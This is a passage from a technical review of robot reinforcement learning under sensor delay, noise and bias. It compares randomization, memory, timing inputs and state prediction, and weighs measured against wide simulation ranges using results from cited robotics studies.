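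- a 2% chance per step of going missing, in which case the last value stayed in place.

Actions arrived 0 to 3 steps late. Fingertip force readings had 20% noise, and each finger's reading had a 5% chance of dropping out.

The bias is much larger than the noise, which makes sense because a constant error does much more harm. The 2% loss is very mild by comparison. It adds less than 1 ms to the average age of the pose, and three losses in a row begin at only about one step in 125,000. Training with this loss prepares a policy for isolated lost frames but not for a hand that covers the object for half a second.

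These pose errors also affect the real robot only indirectly. Chen and colleagues first trained a teacher policy with the noisy pose, then trained a student policy to copy its actions from depth-camera data and touch. Only the student runs on the robot, and it doesn't receive the pose estimate. It picked up a cube in 28 of 30 attempts, but in only 11 with touch removed. The drop shows how much the touch readings matter, but doesn't establish how much simulating errors in them helped.

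### What the training costs

Randomization can make training take much longer. OpenAI's policy learned to turn the block after about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization, but needed about 100 years to do equally well with all the randomizations. The real training time rose from 1.5 hours to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute most of the increase to learning to handle varied physics, and training was still slow without the observation noise. Handa and colleagues trained for 2.5 days on eight graphics processors when they set the randomization ranges automatically, compared with about 32 hours when they chose the ranges by hand.

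Adding delay on its own can barely affect training or make it much harder. Imai and colleagues' policies learned as fast with random delays as without them. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery*, however, found random delays hard to train with. It instead gave half of the simulated robots a constant one-step delay and the other half none, which trained faster and still stopped the shaking. *Multi-Gait Learning* keeps random delays but makes them easier at first, raising the shortest one from two steps to five as training proceeds.

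A policy can also become more cautious than the robot requires. With the upright stick, the soft controller tolerates longer delays than the stiff one but leans further under a steady push, even when there is no delay. A memoryless policy trained on a wide range of delays involves the same compromise, so extending the range far beyond the robot's real delays sacrifices performance for unnecessary protection. Training with delays doesn't always make a policy more cautious, and Imai and colleagues' robot travelled further after it. A policy with information about the current delay can also be cautious only when necessary. Sandha and colleagues' car received its own latency as an input and slowed down only when the latency was long.

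## Memory, timing inputs and state prediction

Injecting delays in training exposes a policy to late observations, but it doesn't give the policy the current observation's delay. If the same observation can arrive after a short or long delay, a memoryless policy has to take the same action in both cases. Sandha and colleagues argue that randomizing the delay is therefore not enough. The policy also needs a history of observations and actions, the measured delay, or a prediction of the present state.

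### One action for two delays

Suppose a conveyor belt carries objects at 0.5 m/s towards a gripper with 2 cm of clearance on each side. The camera image is 40 ms old in half of the training episodes and 200 ms old in the other half. The object is therefore either 2 cm or 10 cm ahead of its observed position, and the image doesn't show which. A policy that minimizes the average squared error aims 6 cm ahead. That is 4 cm off under both delays, so the gripper always misses. A policy that always assumes the same one of the two delays succeeds half the time, and one that is given the delay can succeed every time.

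Aiming for the middle of a range of delays leaves an error of up to

v × (longest delay − shortest delay) / 2

where v is the object's speed. At 0.5 m/s, this gripper can tolerate a range of 80 ms, and at 5 cm/s it can tolerate 800 ms. Randomizing the delay may therefore be all that a slow task needs. Some of the recipes that worked on faster robots, including OpenAI's for the robot hand, also gave the policy memory.

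Malmir and colleagues say, similarly, that randomization in general helps only if the policy can deduce the true state from what it observes. Hidden delays also make learning harder, because the same action in the same state leads to different next states under different delays. A value network that can't distinguish the delays therefore makes noisier predictions.

### Stacking past observations and actions

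The simplest form of memory is a stack. At each control step, the program adds the newest observation or action to a list, removes the oldest, and passes the list to the policy as one input. For a constant delay, the augmented state described earlier (the last observation and the actions since) contains everything the policy needs. If the delay is unknown, the policy can infer it from a longer stack. For example, if the policy commands the arm to move at step 10 and the arm's position first changes in the observation from step 13, the delay is about three steps.

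The stack of past actions has to cover at least the longest delay. Malmir and colleagues allowed for delays of up to 0.3 seconds at 50 steps per second, so one of their policies received 15 past actions. With two joints, that added 30 numbers to an observation of five.

In *RealAnt*, Boney, Sainio and colleagues (2020) gave the policy for a four-legged robot its four most recent observations. A webcam tracks a printed marker on the robot's back, with a measured latency of around 110 ms. The policy runs at 20 steps per second, so the four observations span 150 ms. It learned to stand, turn and walk on the real robot, with about ten minutes of experience for each task.

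In simulation, Boney and colleagues varied the latency and noise of the tracked body position and orientation, always keeping the stack longer than the latency. The paper is inconsistent about the result. According to the text, stacking copes with delays of up to 500 ms, but according to the graph's caption, delays of up to 100 ms did not affect performance and longer ones slowed learning. Both can be true if the robot still learned to walk at 500 ms, but more slowly.

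With stacking, the robot also coped with noise in the observations, but noise in the reward clearly slowed learning. The reward was the robot's forward speed, which the program computed from the noisy positions. These tests varied the latency and noise but not the stack, so they don't show how much worse the robot would have done without stacking.

Pending actions, which the robot has received but not yet carried out, can also help policies trained by imitation. *RAPAC-DP* (2026) adds them as an input to an already trained diffusion policy. It leaves the original network unchanged and trains only a small encoder for the pending actions and some adapter layers, using the original demonstrations, which contain no delay. The paper tests the method on a real arm with latencies of 200 and 450 ms.

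If the robot holds still while it waits, the pending actions carry no information except the length of the wait. *Time-Indexed Skill Success Models for Latency-Aware Skill Selection and Timing* (2026) therefore uses only the delay. Its model predicts each skill's chance of success if it starts after that delay, so a planner can choose which skill to start and when.

### Recurrent policies

A recurrent network doesn't need a fixed stack of past observations, because it learns in training what to store about them. Transformers worked better under the brief sensor failures described earlier.

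The OpenAI team tested whether memory helped on their physical robot hand. They trained three versions of the policy with all the randomizations and again counted consecutive orientations in ten trials of each.

| Policy network | Value network | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Recurrent | 13 | 18.8 | 1–50 |
| Memoryless | Recurrent | 3.5 | 4.7 | 0–15 |
| Memoryless | Memoryless | 3 | 4.6 | 0–15 |

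If we pair every trial in the first row with every trial in the second, the recurrent policy does better in about 78% of the pairs. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. The difference may partly reflect the condition of the hand, because the team tested the three versions at different times and the hand often needed repairs.

Without any randomization, the recurrent and memoryless policies learned equally well in simulation. This suggests the recurrent policy used its memory to adapt to the particular simulator or robot it was running on. After five seconds of simulated handling, its stored numbers were enough to tell in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. So the comparison supports using memory in general but doesn't show how much of the benefit came from dealing with delay.

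Memory also helps little if training never requires it. Sandha and colleagues trained recurrent and memoryless policies on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with no delay. Both kinds failed once computing latency reached 8.24 ms, or two simulation steps.

### Giving the policy the measured delay

A policy doesn't have to infer a delay that the robot can measure. Sandha and colleagues call their method Time-in-State RL. It adds two numbers to the observation:

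input = [ observation, execution latency, sampling interval ]

Execution latency is the time the policy takes to compute an action, and the sampling interval is the time between sensor readings. The value network also receives both numbers. For the 1/18th-scale car, which steers from camera images, these numbers enter the network after the layers that process the image.

Policies were trained on HalfCheetah with latencies of up to 41 ms, with and without the timing inputs. The table gives the highest average reward during training.

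| | Without timing inputs | With timing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 857 | 1,199 |
| Recurrent | 974 | 1,278 |

Adding the two timing inputs helped much more than adding memory. The memoryless policy with timing inputs beat the recurrent policy without them. The recurrent policies also needed about four times as many training iterations. Memory still helped a little when the policy received the timing inputs, possibly because latency also varied slightly within each episode.

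The lap counts given earlier support the same conclusion. At the two longer latencies combined, the real car completed 30 of 48 laps with timing inputs and 18 of 48 without. A gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 40 if the attempts were independent, but they weren't fully independent because each total comes from only three trained networks.

*Chronos Policy* (Wang, Clark and Song, 2026) applies the idea to imitation learning. Its policy receives the time at which each observation was captured and the time at which each action should take effect. The capture times matter when the policy has to work out a speed. An object that moved 1 cm between two images travelled at 50 cm/s if the images were 20 ms apart, but at 5 cm/s if they were 200 ms apart.

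The network is a transformer, which compares pairs of inputs and learns how much each should influence the other. Transformers usually take account of where the inputs stand in the sequence. Wang and colleagues use physical time instead, so the comparison between inputs i and j is

qᵢᵀ R(tⱼ − tᵢ) kⱼ

where q and k are lists of numbers that the network computes from the two inputs, and R is a rotation whose angles depend on the time between them. Shifting every timestamp by the same amount changes nothing.

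During training, the program varies how often each sensor delivers a reading, how late the reading arrives and when the action chunk begins. The next table compares the resulting policy with an ordinary diffusion policy on a simulated conveyor belt whose speed varies.

| Success on the conveyor task | Diffusion policy | Chronos Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing as in training | 73.1% | 82.0% |
| Moderate changes in observation timing | 15.6% | 77.6% |
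| Inference delays of up to 200 ms | 1.8% | 76.4% |
| Observation timing and inference delay both changed | 0% | 32.7% |

The diffusion policy had neither timestamps nor varied timing in training, so this table can't separate their effects. Another test varied the timing in training without supplying timestamps, which raised the diffusion policy's average success across five altered conditions from 6.3% to only 26.9%. Chronos Policy's three results under altered timing mean it would average at least 37% over five such conditions, even if it failed completely in the other two. This is good evidence that the policy needs timestamps and not just practice with varied timing, at least when objects move.

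Timestamps helped less when a robot had to pivot an object using vision and force readings, raising success from 51.3% to 60.2% with delays of up to 200 ms. That task doesn't require the policy to predict where a moving target will be.

### Predicting the present state

Instead of learning how to act under each delay, a policy can act on a prediction of the present. Control engineers have done this since the 1950s with the Smith predictor, which runs a model of the robot alongside the real one. If the measurement is τ seconds old, the controller uses

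estimate = model now + (measurement − model τ seconds ago)

For example, in the model, a hand is at 30 cm now and was at 22 cm 100 ms ago. The measurement from 100 ms ago was 21 cm, so the model was 1 cm too high, and subtracting that error from 30 cm gives a current estimate of 29 cm. Deng and Yang (2026), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays*, point out that this method requires accurate knowledge of the robot and the delay, and that performance suffers when the delay varies randomly.

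Their own problem is harder because one robot has to follow another that a person is moving by hand, and no list of past commands includes the person's next movement. A recurrent network estimates the leading robot's current position from delayed readings, and a learned policy adds corrections to an ordinary controller.

Deng and Yang also describe a fault in an earlier kind of predictor, whose output stays constant until a new reading arrives and then jumps. As with hold-last-value, the jump looks like a sudden burst of speed, and the controller reacts to it. Their network avoids this by adding a small predicted movement at every control step, so the estimate keeps moving between readings. The network restarts from each new reading, so a large prediction error could still produce a jump. They report better tracking than earlier methods on Franka Panda arms, including under long and highly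 variable delays.

#### Late observations in the wrong order

Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, keep observations that arrive late, because partial ones can still add information, and put them back in order. Their method, DA-Dreamer, learns a model of the world that can predict the next state with or without a new observation. It then works as follows:

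1. The program stores its estimate of the state from just before the earliest missing observation.
2. When observations arrive, it sorts them by timestamp.
3. It recomputes the estimate from the stored point to the present, using each observation that has arrived and the model's prediction wherever one is missing.
4. The policy acts on the final estimate.

When an observation arrives late, the program has to go back and recompute its estimate, because the latest estimate may have lost information that the late observation makes useful. Suppose the correct action depends on whether a light has flashed an odd or even number of times. With one observation missing, odd and even are equally likely, and the estimate no longer records how many flashes the other observations showed. When the missing observation arrives, the program has to recount the flashes across all the observations.

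Karamzade and colleagues tested DA-Dreamer on four simulated arm tasks with camera images and only 50 steps per attempt. They compared it with a memoryless agent that treated the newest available image as current.

| Success | Memoryless, 0–5 steps late | DA-Dreamer, 0–5 steps late | Memoryless, about 20 steps late | DA-Dreamer, about 20 steps late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button behind a wall | 99% | 90% | 12% | 91% |
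| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slide a plate | 69% | 97% | 5% | 45% |
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

Under short delays, prediction clearly helped on only one task, but under long delays it helped on every task except closing the drawer. The 45% for sliding the plate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of ±33 points. An agent that stopped and waited for each image failed almost completely on three of the four tasks, even under short delays.

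Another test compared DA-Dreamer with the same learning algorithm using a plain stack of observations, on six simulated robots that did not use cameras. With delays of 0 to 10 steps, DA-Dreamer earned a reward of 1,854 on the humanoid, and stacking earned 522. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, stacking earned 2,982 under longer delays of up to 20 steps, and DA-Dreamer earned 1,714. Stacking is therefore a reasonable first attempt on a simple robot.

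A predictor can sometimes work with a policy that never trained with delay. Karamzade and colleagues trained DA-Dreamer without delay and tested it with delays of 0 to 10 steps. It did worse than the version trained with delay on three of the six robots, about as well on two and better on one. On HalfCheetah, its reward fell from 4,985 to 2,642.

#### Predicting in one jump

DA-Dreamer predicts one step at a time, so each prediction inherits the errors of the one before. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) gives a bound on the accumulated error after a delay of d steps:

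error ≤ ε × (Lᵈ − 1) / (L − 1)

Here ε is the largest error of a single prediction, and L limits how much a difference between two states can grow in one step. If L is 1.1, the bound is about 11 times ε after 8 steps and about 200 times ε after 32.

The paper's method, DFBT, avoids this chain by using a transformer to predict all the missing states at once from the last observation and the actions and rewards since then. The proof that this is better assumes that the direct predictions are accurate enough, so the evidence for DFBT is mainly experimental.

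The next table gives results under random delays. A score of 1 equals the reward of the standard algorithm SAC without delay, and 0 equals the reward from random actions. "Augmented state" is SAC with the last observation and the actions taken since then as input.

| | 1–8 steps | 1–32 steps | 1–128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, DFBT | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| HalfCheetah, augmented state | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
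| Hopper, DFBT | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Hopper, augmented state | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Walker2d, DFBT | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Walker2d, augmented state | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

DFBT scored far higher than the plain augmented state in every case, but its score of 0.14 on Hopper is still close to random. Better algorithms that use the augmented state narrow the gap. One of them, BPQL, slightly beat DFBT on HalfCheetah with delays of up to 32 steps, and it beat DFBT on all three robots with a constant delay of 8 steps.

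DFBT learned its predictions from a large set of recordings made without delay. When it learned them during reinforcement learning instead, its score on Walker2d with a constant delay of 32 steps fell from 0.64 to 0.09. DFBT took about 4 ms to make its predictions whatever the delay, whereas the time for one step-by-step predictor rose from 1.9 ms at a delay of 8 steps to 26.5 ms at 128.

### Learning from a teacher with the true state

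In teacher-student training, one policy learns the task with information that the robot won't have, and a second policy learns to imitate it:

1. The teacher trains in simulation with the true state, which makes the task easier to learn.
2. The student controls the simulated robot using delayed, noisy or missing observations.
3. At every step, the program records the action the teacher would have taken in the true state.
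4. The student learns to produce that action from its own observations, usually with some memory.

When the student controls the robot, it also learns to recover from its own mistakes. The DFBT paper describes an earlier method, DIDA, that applies this approach to delay. DIDA's student receives the last observation and the actions taken since, and imitates an expert that had no delay.

The student can't copy a teacher's choice if it depends on information the student can't infer. On the conveyor belt, the teacher always reaches for the object's true position. A memoryless student sees the same image with two different correct answers, one for each delay, so it learns to aim 6 cm ahead as a compromise and misses under both. Even with a good teacher, the student needs the delay as an input or enough history to infer it.

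The teacher also never demonstrates how to gather information. If an object may be behind a box, the teacher already has its position and reaches straight for it. A student with a camera should first move to look behind the box, but the teacher's actions don't show it how. Further reinforcement learning with the student's own observations can teach this, because looking earns more reward when it improves the result.

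### When history, predictions and timestamps mislead

An imitation policy that receives its past actions can learn to repeat them instead of responding to new observations. In smooth demonstrations, each command is nearly the same as the one before, so repeating the last action matches most of the data. With such a policy, a robot may stay still after stopping, or continue a movement after the target has moved. To check for this, an engineer can change the image while keeping the history fixed. If the command hardly changes when it should, the policy is relying too much on its past actions. Reinforcement learning is less prone to this problem because repeating a bad action lowers the reward.

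A stack may also fail outside the delays it trained with. Karamzade and colleagues trained policies with delays of 0 to 20 steps and tested them on parts of that range. The stacking policy improved little when delays were 0 to 10 steps and got much worse when they were 10 to 20, while DA-Dreamer improved under the shorter delays and stayed steady under the longer ones.

Contact is difficult for predictors because a tiny difference in position can change what happens next. A finger passing 1 mm in front of a cup leaves it in place, but the same finger passing 1 mm further back may tip it over. L then becomes very large, so the error bound above is of little use. Prediction can still work when contacts are regular and common in the training data, as they were for DFBT's simulated robots, whose feet hit the ground constantly. No predictor can account for an unexpected collision until a new reading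 arrives.

Timestamps and measured delays can be wrong too. On a real robot, Chronos Policy has to estimate the inference time from earlier runs, because the current run hasn't finished. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) tested such errors by giving policies false delay values in simulation. In one test, the value was randomly one step too low, correct or one step too high. In another, it jumped to the maximum 10% of the time. Performance fell gradually in both tests, and the paper's method did better with false values than real-time chunking did with correct ones.

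These errors changed from one run of the model to the next, whereas a constant timestamp error is more like a sensor bias. On Wu and colleagues' robot, the camera's timestamp came 17.7 ms after the image, so an object moving at 0.5 m/s would be about 9 mm further along than the timestamp implied. A policy trained with exact capture times would make that error on every attempt, but it could learn to allow for the offset if its training data had the same one.

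## How closely the simulated sensors must match the real ones

A policy can learn to allow for a delay or an offset only if its training includes one, so engineers have to choose which values to simulate. Some measure the robot's sensor pipeline and simulate what they measured. Others draw the values from wide ranges, because a measurement may be wrong or go out of date. Still others argue that a well-designed policy needs little randomization of any kind.

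### The case for measuring

A range that is wider than necessary can lengthen training and reduce performance. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that a guessed range may not include the real system. An engineer who has measured the robot can use a narrow range around the measured values.

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the latency from sensor to actuator on the robot, along with its variation, and reproducing both in simulation. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) describes a four-rotor drone trained this way. Its designers set the delay in each training episode between 30 and 40 ms, based on the latency they had measured on the working system.

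### The case for wide ranges

A measurement describes a robot and its computer only as they were on the day it was taken. When D'Ambrosio and colleagues moved their table tennis robot to a new computer, its vision network ran in half the time. Handa and colleagues simulated random delays because the inference rate of their robot hand's software kept changing. Repairs often changed OpenAI's robot hand too. After such a change, a policy trained on a wide range of simulated conditions may keep working where one trained on a narrow range fails. Training on a wide range of delays can also lead a policy with memory to learn to infer the current delay.

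An accurate measurement can make a policy worse if the simulator leaves something out. D'Ambrosio and colleagues measured the mass, friction and bounciness of their equipment, but policies trained with the measured values did worse on the robot than policies trained with hand-tuned ones. They suspected that the tuned values made up for the ball's spin, which the simulator did not model. After they added spin and fitted a new paddle, measured values worked about as well as the old tuned ones, with one exception. The paddle's measured bounciness was 0.84, but the simulated value that worked best was 0.44, probably because the simulator models the soft paddle surface as rigid. Similarly, if a simulated arm speeds up too quickly, a simulated latency longer than the measured one might give better results.

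*Remember Where You Walk* (2026) used wide ranges, training a legged robot to explore with delays of up to 60 ms in its readings of the ground's height and errors of up to 20 cm in its estimated position. A wide range should also include mild conditions. Handa and colleagues ran some of their simulated hands without random noise, and found this important because the software adds no artificial noise on the real hand.

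Many engineers measure the real delay and then train the policy on a wider range around it. For example, *Booster Gym* measured a round trip of 9 to 12 ms from sending a command to seeing the joint move, and trained with delays of 0 to 20 ms, which leaves room for error on both sides.

### A walking robot that needed no randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained walking policies for Laikago, a four-legged robot, without randomizing its physics or latency. The policies worked on the real robot straight away. An earlier team's policies, which used the same robot model and similar gaits, had needed further adaptation on the hardware.

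Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their motor controllers were soft, meaning they pulled each joint only gently towards its target angle. To test this, they reversed each choice and trained new policies with and without randomization of the robot's mass, inertia, motor stiffness and latency. The next table shows the longest latency and the strongest sideways push that the simulated robot withstood without falling. A pacing robot moves both legs on one side together, and a trotting robot moves diagonal pairs of legs together.

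| Policy | Latency | Push | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, original design | 17 ms | 43 N | worked |
| Pacing, no velocity estimate | 12 ms | 22 N | failed |
| Pacing, no velocity estimate, randomized | 38 ms | 13 N | failed |
| Trotting, original design | 17 ms | 50 N | worked |
| Trotting, stiff motors | 17 ms | 18 N | failed |
| Trotting, stiff motors, randomized | 41 ms | 12 N | failed |

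Randomization more than doubled the latency the redesigned policies could tolerate, but the real robot didn't need the extra tolerance because its latency was usually below 4 ms. The pacing robot still fell sideways because its policy had no measurement of sideways speed. Adding random pushes during training didn't help either.

Randomization also made the robot slower. With the original design, trotting policies reached 1.1 m/s without randomization and 0.9 m/s with it, both in simulation and on the real robot. The training varied four things at once, so it's unclear how much of the slowdown came from the simulated latency.

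When Xie and colleagues randomized only the latency, by up to 20 ms, the longest latency the policy could handle rose from 17 to 32 ms, both in simulation and on the real robot. They recommend testing in simulation which errors a policy is sensitive to, then randomizing only those. On a robot with a long latency, such as Minitaur, latency would be one of them.

### Table tennis with five measured latencies

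D'Ambrosio and colleagues tested directly what happens when the simulated latency is wrong. Their robot is an industrial arm mounted on a gantry, a sliding frame that carries the arm along and towards the table. It had to return balls from a throwing machine. The team logged timestamps throughout the software and separately timed how long the arm and gantry took to carry out a command. These are the latencies they measured:

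| Component | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ball position | 40 ms | 8.2 ms |
| Arm position | 29 ms | 8.2 ms |
| Gantry position | 33 ms | 9.0 ms |
| Arm command | 71 ms | 5.7 ms |
| Gantry command | 64.5 ms | 11.5 ms |

At the start of each simulated episode, the program drew a latency for each component from a normal distribution with that component's mean and standard deviation. The average delay from the ball's position to the arm's response was therefore 40 + 71 = 111 ms. A ball hit by an amateur crosses the whole table in about 400 ms.

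To find out how accurate these values had to be, the team trained policies with all five latencies at 0%, 20%, 50%, 100% or 150% of the measured ones. The experiment went as follows:

1. They trained ten policies per setting, each on about 60 million simulated throws.
2. They kept only the policies that earned at least 97.5% of the maximum reward in simulation.
3. On the real robot, each of these policies faced three rounds of 50 balls.
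4. The robot scored one point for touching a ball and another for returning it to the far side, so a perfect average was 2.0.

Policies trained with the measured latencies scored 1.83 on average, and those trained with half the measured latency scored 1.33. Policies trained with 0%, 20% or 150% of the measured latency had very poor average scores. The robot can't return a ball without touching it, so a score of 1.83 means that it returned between 83% and 92% of the balls, and 1.33 means between 33% and 67%.

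A latency error matters this much because the ball is fast. Halving the latency in simulation made the delay from ball to arm about 55 ms too short. At the throwing machine's launch speed of about 7 m/s, the ball travels nearly 40 cm in that time.

Still, one policy trained with no latency averaged 1.54 on the real robot, so leaving out latency made success unreliable rather than impossible, at least on this task. *i-Sim2Real* (Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues, 2022) had reported that transfer to the same kind of robot "completely failed" without simulated sensor latency.

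#### Wrong latencies and wide ranges

These results are strong evidence against simulating the wrong latency, but they provide little evidence about randomizing latency over a wide range. In the 50% setting, the simulated latency of the arm's commands had a mean of 35.5 ms and a standard deviation of 4.0 ms. The real mean of 71 ms was almost nine standard deviations away, so the policies practically never trained with it. In the 150% setting, the real mean was five standard deviations away. A test of wide randomization would keep the mean at 71 ms and increase the spread.

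All five latencies also changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them has to be accurate. An engineer with limited time can't tell from it whether to measure the cameras' latency or the arm's first.

Keeping only the policies that did well in simulation separates poor transfer from poor training, but it left few policies in some settings. About seven in ten passed with the measured latencies, and four in ten with latencies set to 0% or 20% of the measured values. The results also come from one task and from very small networks, with about 1,000 parameters each. These networks received the last eight positions of the ball and the robot, which gave them some information about the timing. A policy that receives only the current positions might need a closer match.

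#### Noise and bias in the same experiment

In normal training, the ball's position had a random error at every step of up to 4 cm in either direction, which is the width of a table tennis ball. Doubling this noise or removing it hardly affected scores on the real robot. The policy receives eight past positions, so it can average out some of the noise, and the robot's software also smooths the real readings before the policy receives them.

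Bias in the simulated ball position was much more harmful, as expected for an error that averaging can't remove. Adding a constant 4 cm offset to the normal noise cut the score by 36% and the number of returned balls by roughly 80%. Only three in ten policies did well enough in simulation to be tested on the robot, so this result comes from very few networks.

The policies had probably learned to subtract the 4 cm, which the real readings didn't contain. This result therefore isn't evidence against drawing a new offset for each episode.

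The robot was also sensitive to the simulated physics. Making the ball 2% bouncier lowered the score by 25%. On this task, latency was one of several things the simulation had to match closely, but the amount of zero-mean noise could differ a lot from the real value.

#### A wrong latency in a catching task

D'Ambrosio and colleagues repeated the latency experiment with a robot that catches thrown balls in a lacrosse net. Policies trained with 0%, 20% or 50% of the assumed latency caught at most 10% of the balls. Those trained with 100% and 150% did about equally well, and one of the 150% policies matched the 85 to 90% catch rate of policies that were trained further on the real robot.

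This contradicted the table tennis result, so the team investigated and found that the latency in the configuration file was wrong. The true value was much closer to the 150% setting. The finding supports both sides of the dispute, because an accurate latency worked best but the team was mistaken about which value was accurate. Training a few policies with different latencies and comparing them on the robot is a useful way to check the measured latency.

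### Adding delay and noise on the real robot

The first table tennis experiment changed only the simulator. In a second experiment, D'Ambrosio and colleagues took three good policies trained with the measured latencies and degraded the real robot's observations by lowering the cameras' frame rate, delaying the ball positions in a queue, or adding errors to them.

The robot played about as well as before until the frame rate fell from its normal 125 images per second to 50, or the latency reached 150 ms. Its performance then dropped sharply, because it swung too late and hit almost every ball into the net. Noise reduced performance more gradually, although even moderate noise made the robot's movements jittery.

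Relative to its size, bias again did more harm than noise. Errors between −1 and 7 cm, which average 3 cm, did as much harm as errors between −8 and 8 cm, which average zero. The biased errors were typically smaller, with a root mean square of about 3.8 cm compared with 4.6 cm.

The tolerance for delay is surprising after the first experiment. In training, the ball's latency had a mean of 40 ms and a standard deviation of 8.2 ms, so 150 ms was far outside anything the policies had met. There are at least two possible explanations for why they coped with so much extra delay:

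- The second experiment delayed only the ball's position. The first also changed the latencies of the arm and gantry, and those may need a closer match.
- The robot's software uses timestamps to interpolate or extrapolate each reading to the time of the current control step. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suspect that this did much to protect the policies from delay.

Neither experiment tests these explanations. To test the second, the team could repeat the delays with the interpolation switched off.

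The team also reports that reducing variation in latency improved performance more than reducing the latency itself, because policies could learn in simulation to compensate for a steady latency. An engineer may therefore gain more by removing jitter from the robot's software than by reproducing it in the simulator.

### Swift's model of its own perception errors

A mean and a standard deviation can't describe an error that depends on what the robot is doing. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem with Swift, a racing drone that estimates its position from its own camera and motion sensors. Fast flight blurs the camera image, and the estimated position can then drift far from the true one.

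They built a model of these errors from real flights:

1. They trained a first policy in a simulator with exact observations.
2. The real drone flew the race track under this policy, which received the drone's position from a motion-capture system. Meanwhile, a computer recorded the estimates from the drone's own sensors.
3. Subtracting the motion-capture values from those estimates gave the errors in position, velocity and orientation.
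4. They fitted a Gaussian process to each of the nine error components. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that learns which curves fit the data and can draw new ones at random. Here, the errors depended on the drone's true state.
5. They trained the policy further in simulation, with errors drawn from this model and corrections to the simulated physics from the same flights.

Kaufmann and colleagues needed only three flights, about 50 seconds in total, to collect enough data to simulate the drone's sensor errors. Each simulated error changed smoothly over time, as drift does. They didn't randomize the drone's physics.

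Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. When the team repeated the measurements with the improved policy and trained it again, lap times in simulation changed by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round of measurement was apparently enough for this track.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift with a policy trained with randomized observations and physics. With exact observations and simple physics, both policies completed the track. With realistic errors in either the observations or the physics, the randomized policy couldn't complete a lap, while Swift still succeeded.

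This comparison took place in simulation, and the observation errors came from the same model that Swift had trained with. The test therefore favoured Swift, as Kaufmann and colleagues partly acknowledge. For a fairer comparison, they gave the other methods access to the error model too. All of them then completed more of the track, but only Swift finished it reliably. The result shows that an error model is useful while it stays accurate, but not how Swift would compare with a randomized policy if the errors changed. The team warns that Swift can fail if the track looks different from how it did in training, for example because of the lighting.

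A robot can also learn to reduce its perception errors if the simulator models them realistically. It has no reason to learn this if the simulated noise stays the same whatever it does. Ma, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators*, used real camera data to build the noise model for a four-legged robot that plays badminton. They report that this noise model encouraged active perception, or moving in ways that help the robot see.

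### Measured values against wide ranges in 2026

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, made the comparison that the table tennis study lacks. A simulated pendulum with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5 stood in for the real robot, and the engineer's initial guess for both values was 1.0. Rizvi and Tomar varied how many test runs were used to estimate the two values and how widely training randomized them around the estimate. Each combination used ten training runs. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

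| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Initial guess, no randomization | −771 |
| No measurement, wide range that includes the true values | −749 |
| Estimate from 10 test runs, no randomization | −344 |
| Estimate from 50 test runs, no randomization | −337 |

The wide range was hardly better than the wrong guess, although it included the true pendulum's values. Once some measurements were available, randomizing around the estimate only made the results worse. Varying the values by 50% in either direction lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

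The estimates didn't have to be exact. After 50 test runs, the combined error in mass and length was still 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. Different combinations of mass and length may produce similar enough motion for the same policy to work.

This favours measuring, but the conditions suited it, since the simulator had the right equations and only two numbers, a mass and a length, were unknown. Rizvi and Tomar name latency, contact and unmodelled friction as errors that fitting those two numbers can't remove, and they expect wide ranges to be more useful for those errors. Randomizing widely did help when they made the initial guess even worse and no measurements were available. They report no tests of policies with memory, which might have estimated the mass and length while swinging the pendulum.

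A test with drone hardware gives some direct evidence about timing. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) calibrated the delay before a drone's low-level controller responds to commands, then randomized the calibrated values in training. This made no significant difference once training also included random forces and random variation in the drone's response. The delay averaged only about 20 ms, so the policy could correct a badly timed command soon afterwards. The other two kinds of randomization may also have prepared the policy for timing errors, so the result doesn't show that calibration alone would have been enough.

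The pattern of delays can matter more than their average. *CALF* (2026), which presents a framework for training policies that communicate over a network, reports that training with a constant delay of 50 ms made policies only partly robust. Jitter and lost messages caused most of the drop in performance, and measuring only the average latency would miss both. By contrast, the humanoid in *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* stopped shaking after training with a crude mixture of no delay and a one-step delay. How much detail the simulation needs therefore seems to depend on how irregular the real delays are.

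Another option is to run the robot's actual software inside the simulator, so that some of the timing doesn't have to be modelled. Menlo's *Noise is all you need to bridge the sim-to-real locomotion gap* (2026), a company blog post, describes doing this for a pair of robot legs. The robot's control program reads simulated motion sensors and commands simulated motors over imitations of the real data connections. The motors' datasheet gives a response time of 0.4 ms, but the simulated motors reply after a random delay of 0.4 to 2 ms. The post shows the real legs walking and recovering from pushes, but doesn't compare the method with ordinary training. The method still depends on a chosen range for the motor delay, and the post doesn't explain where the 2 ms limit comes from.

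## How robustness to the sensor pipeline is measured

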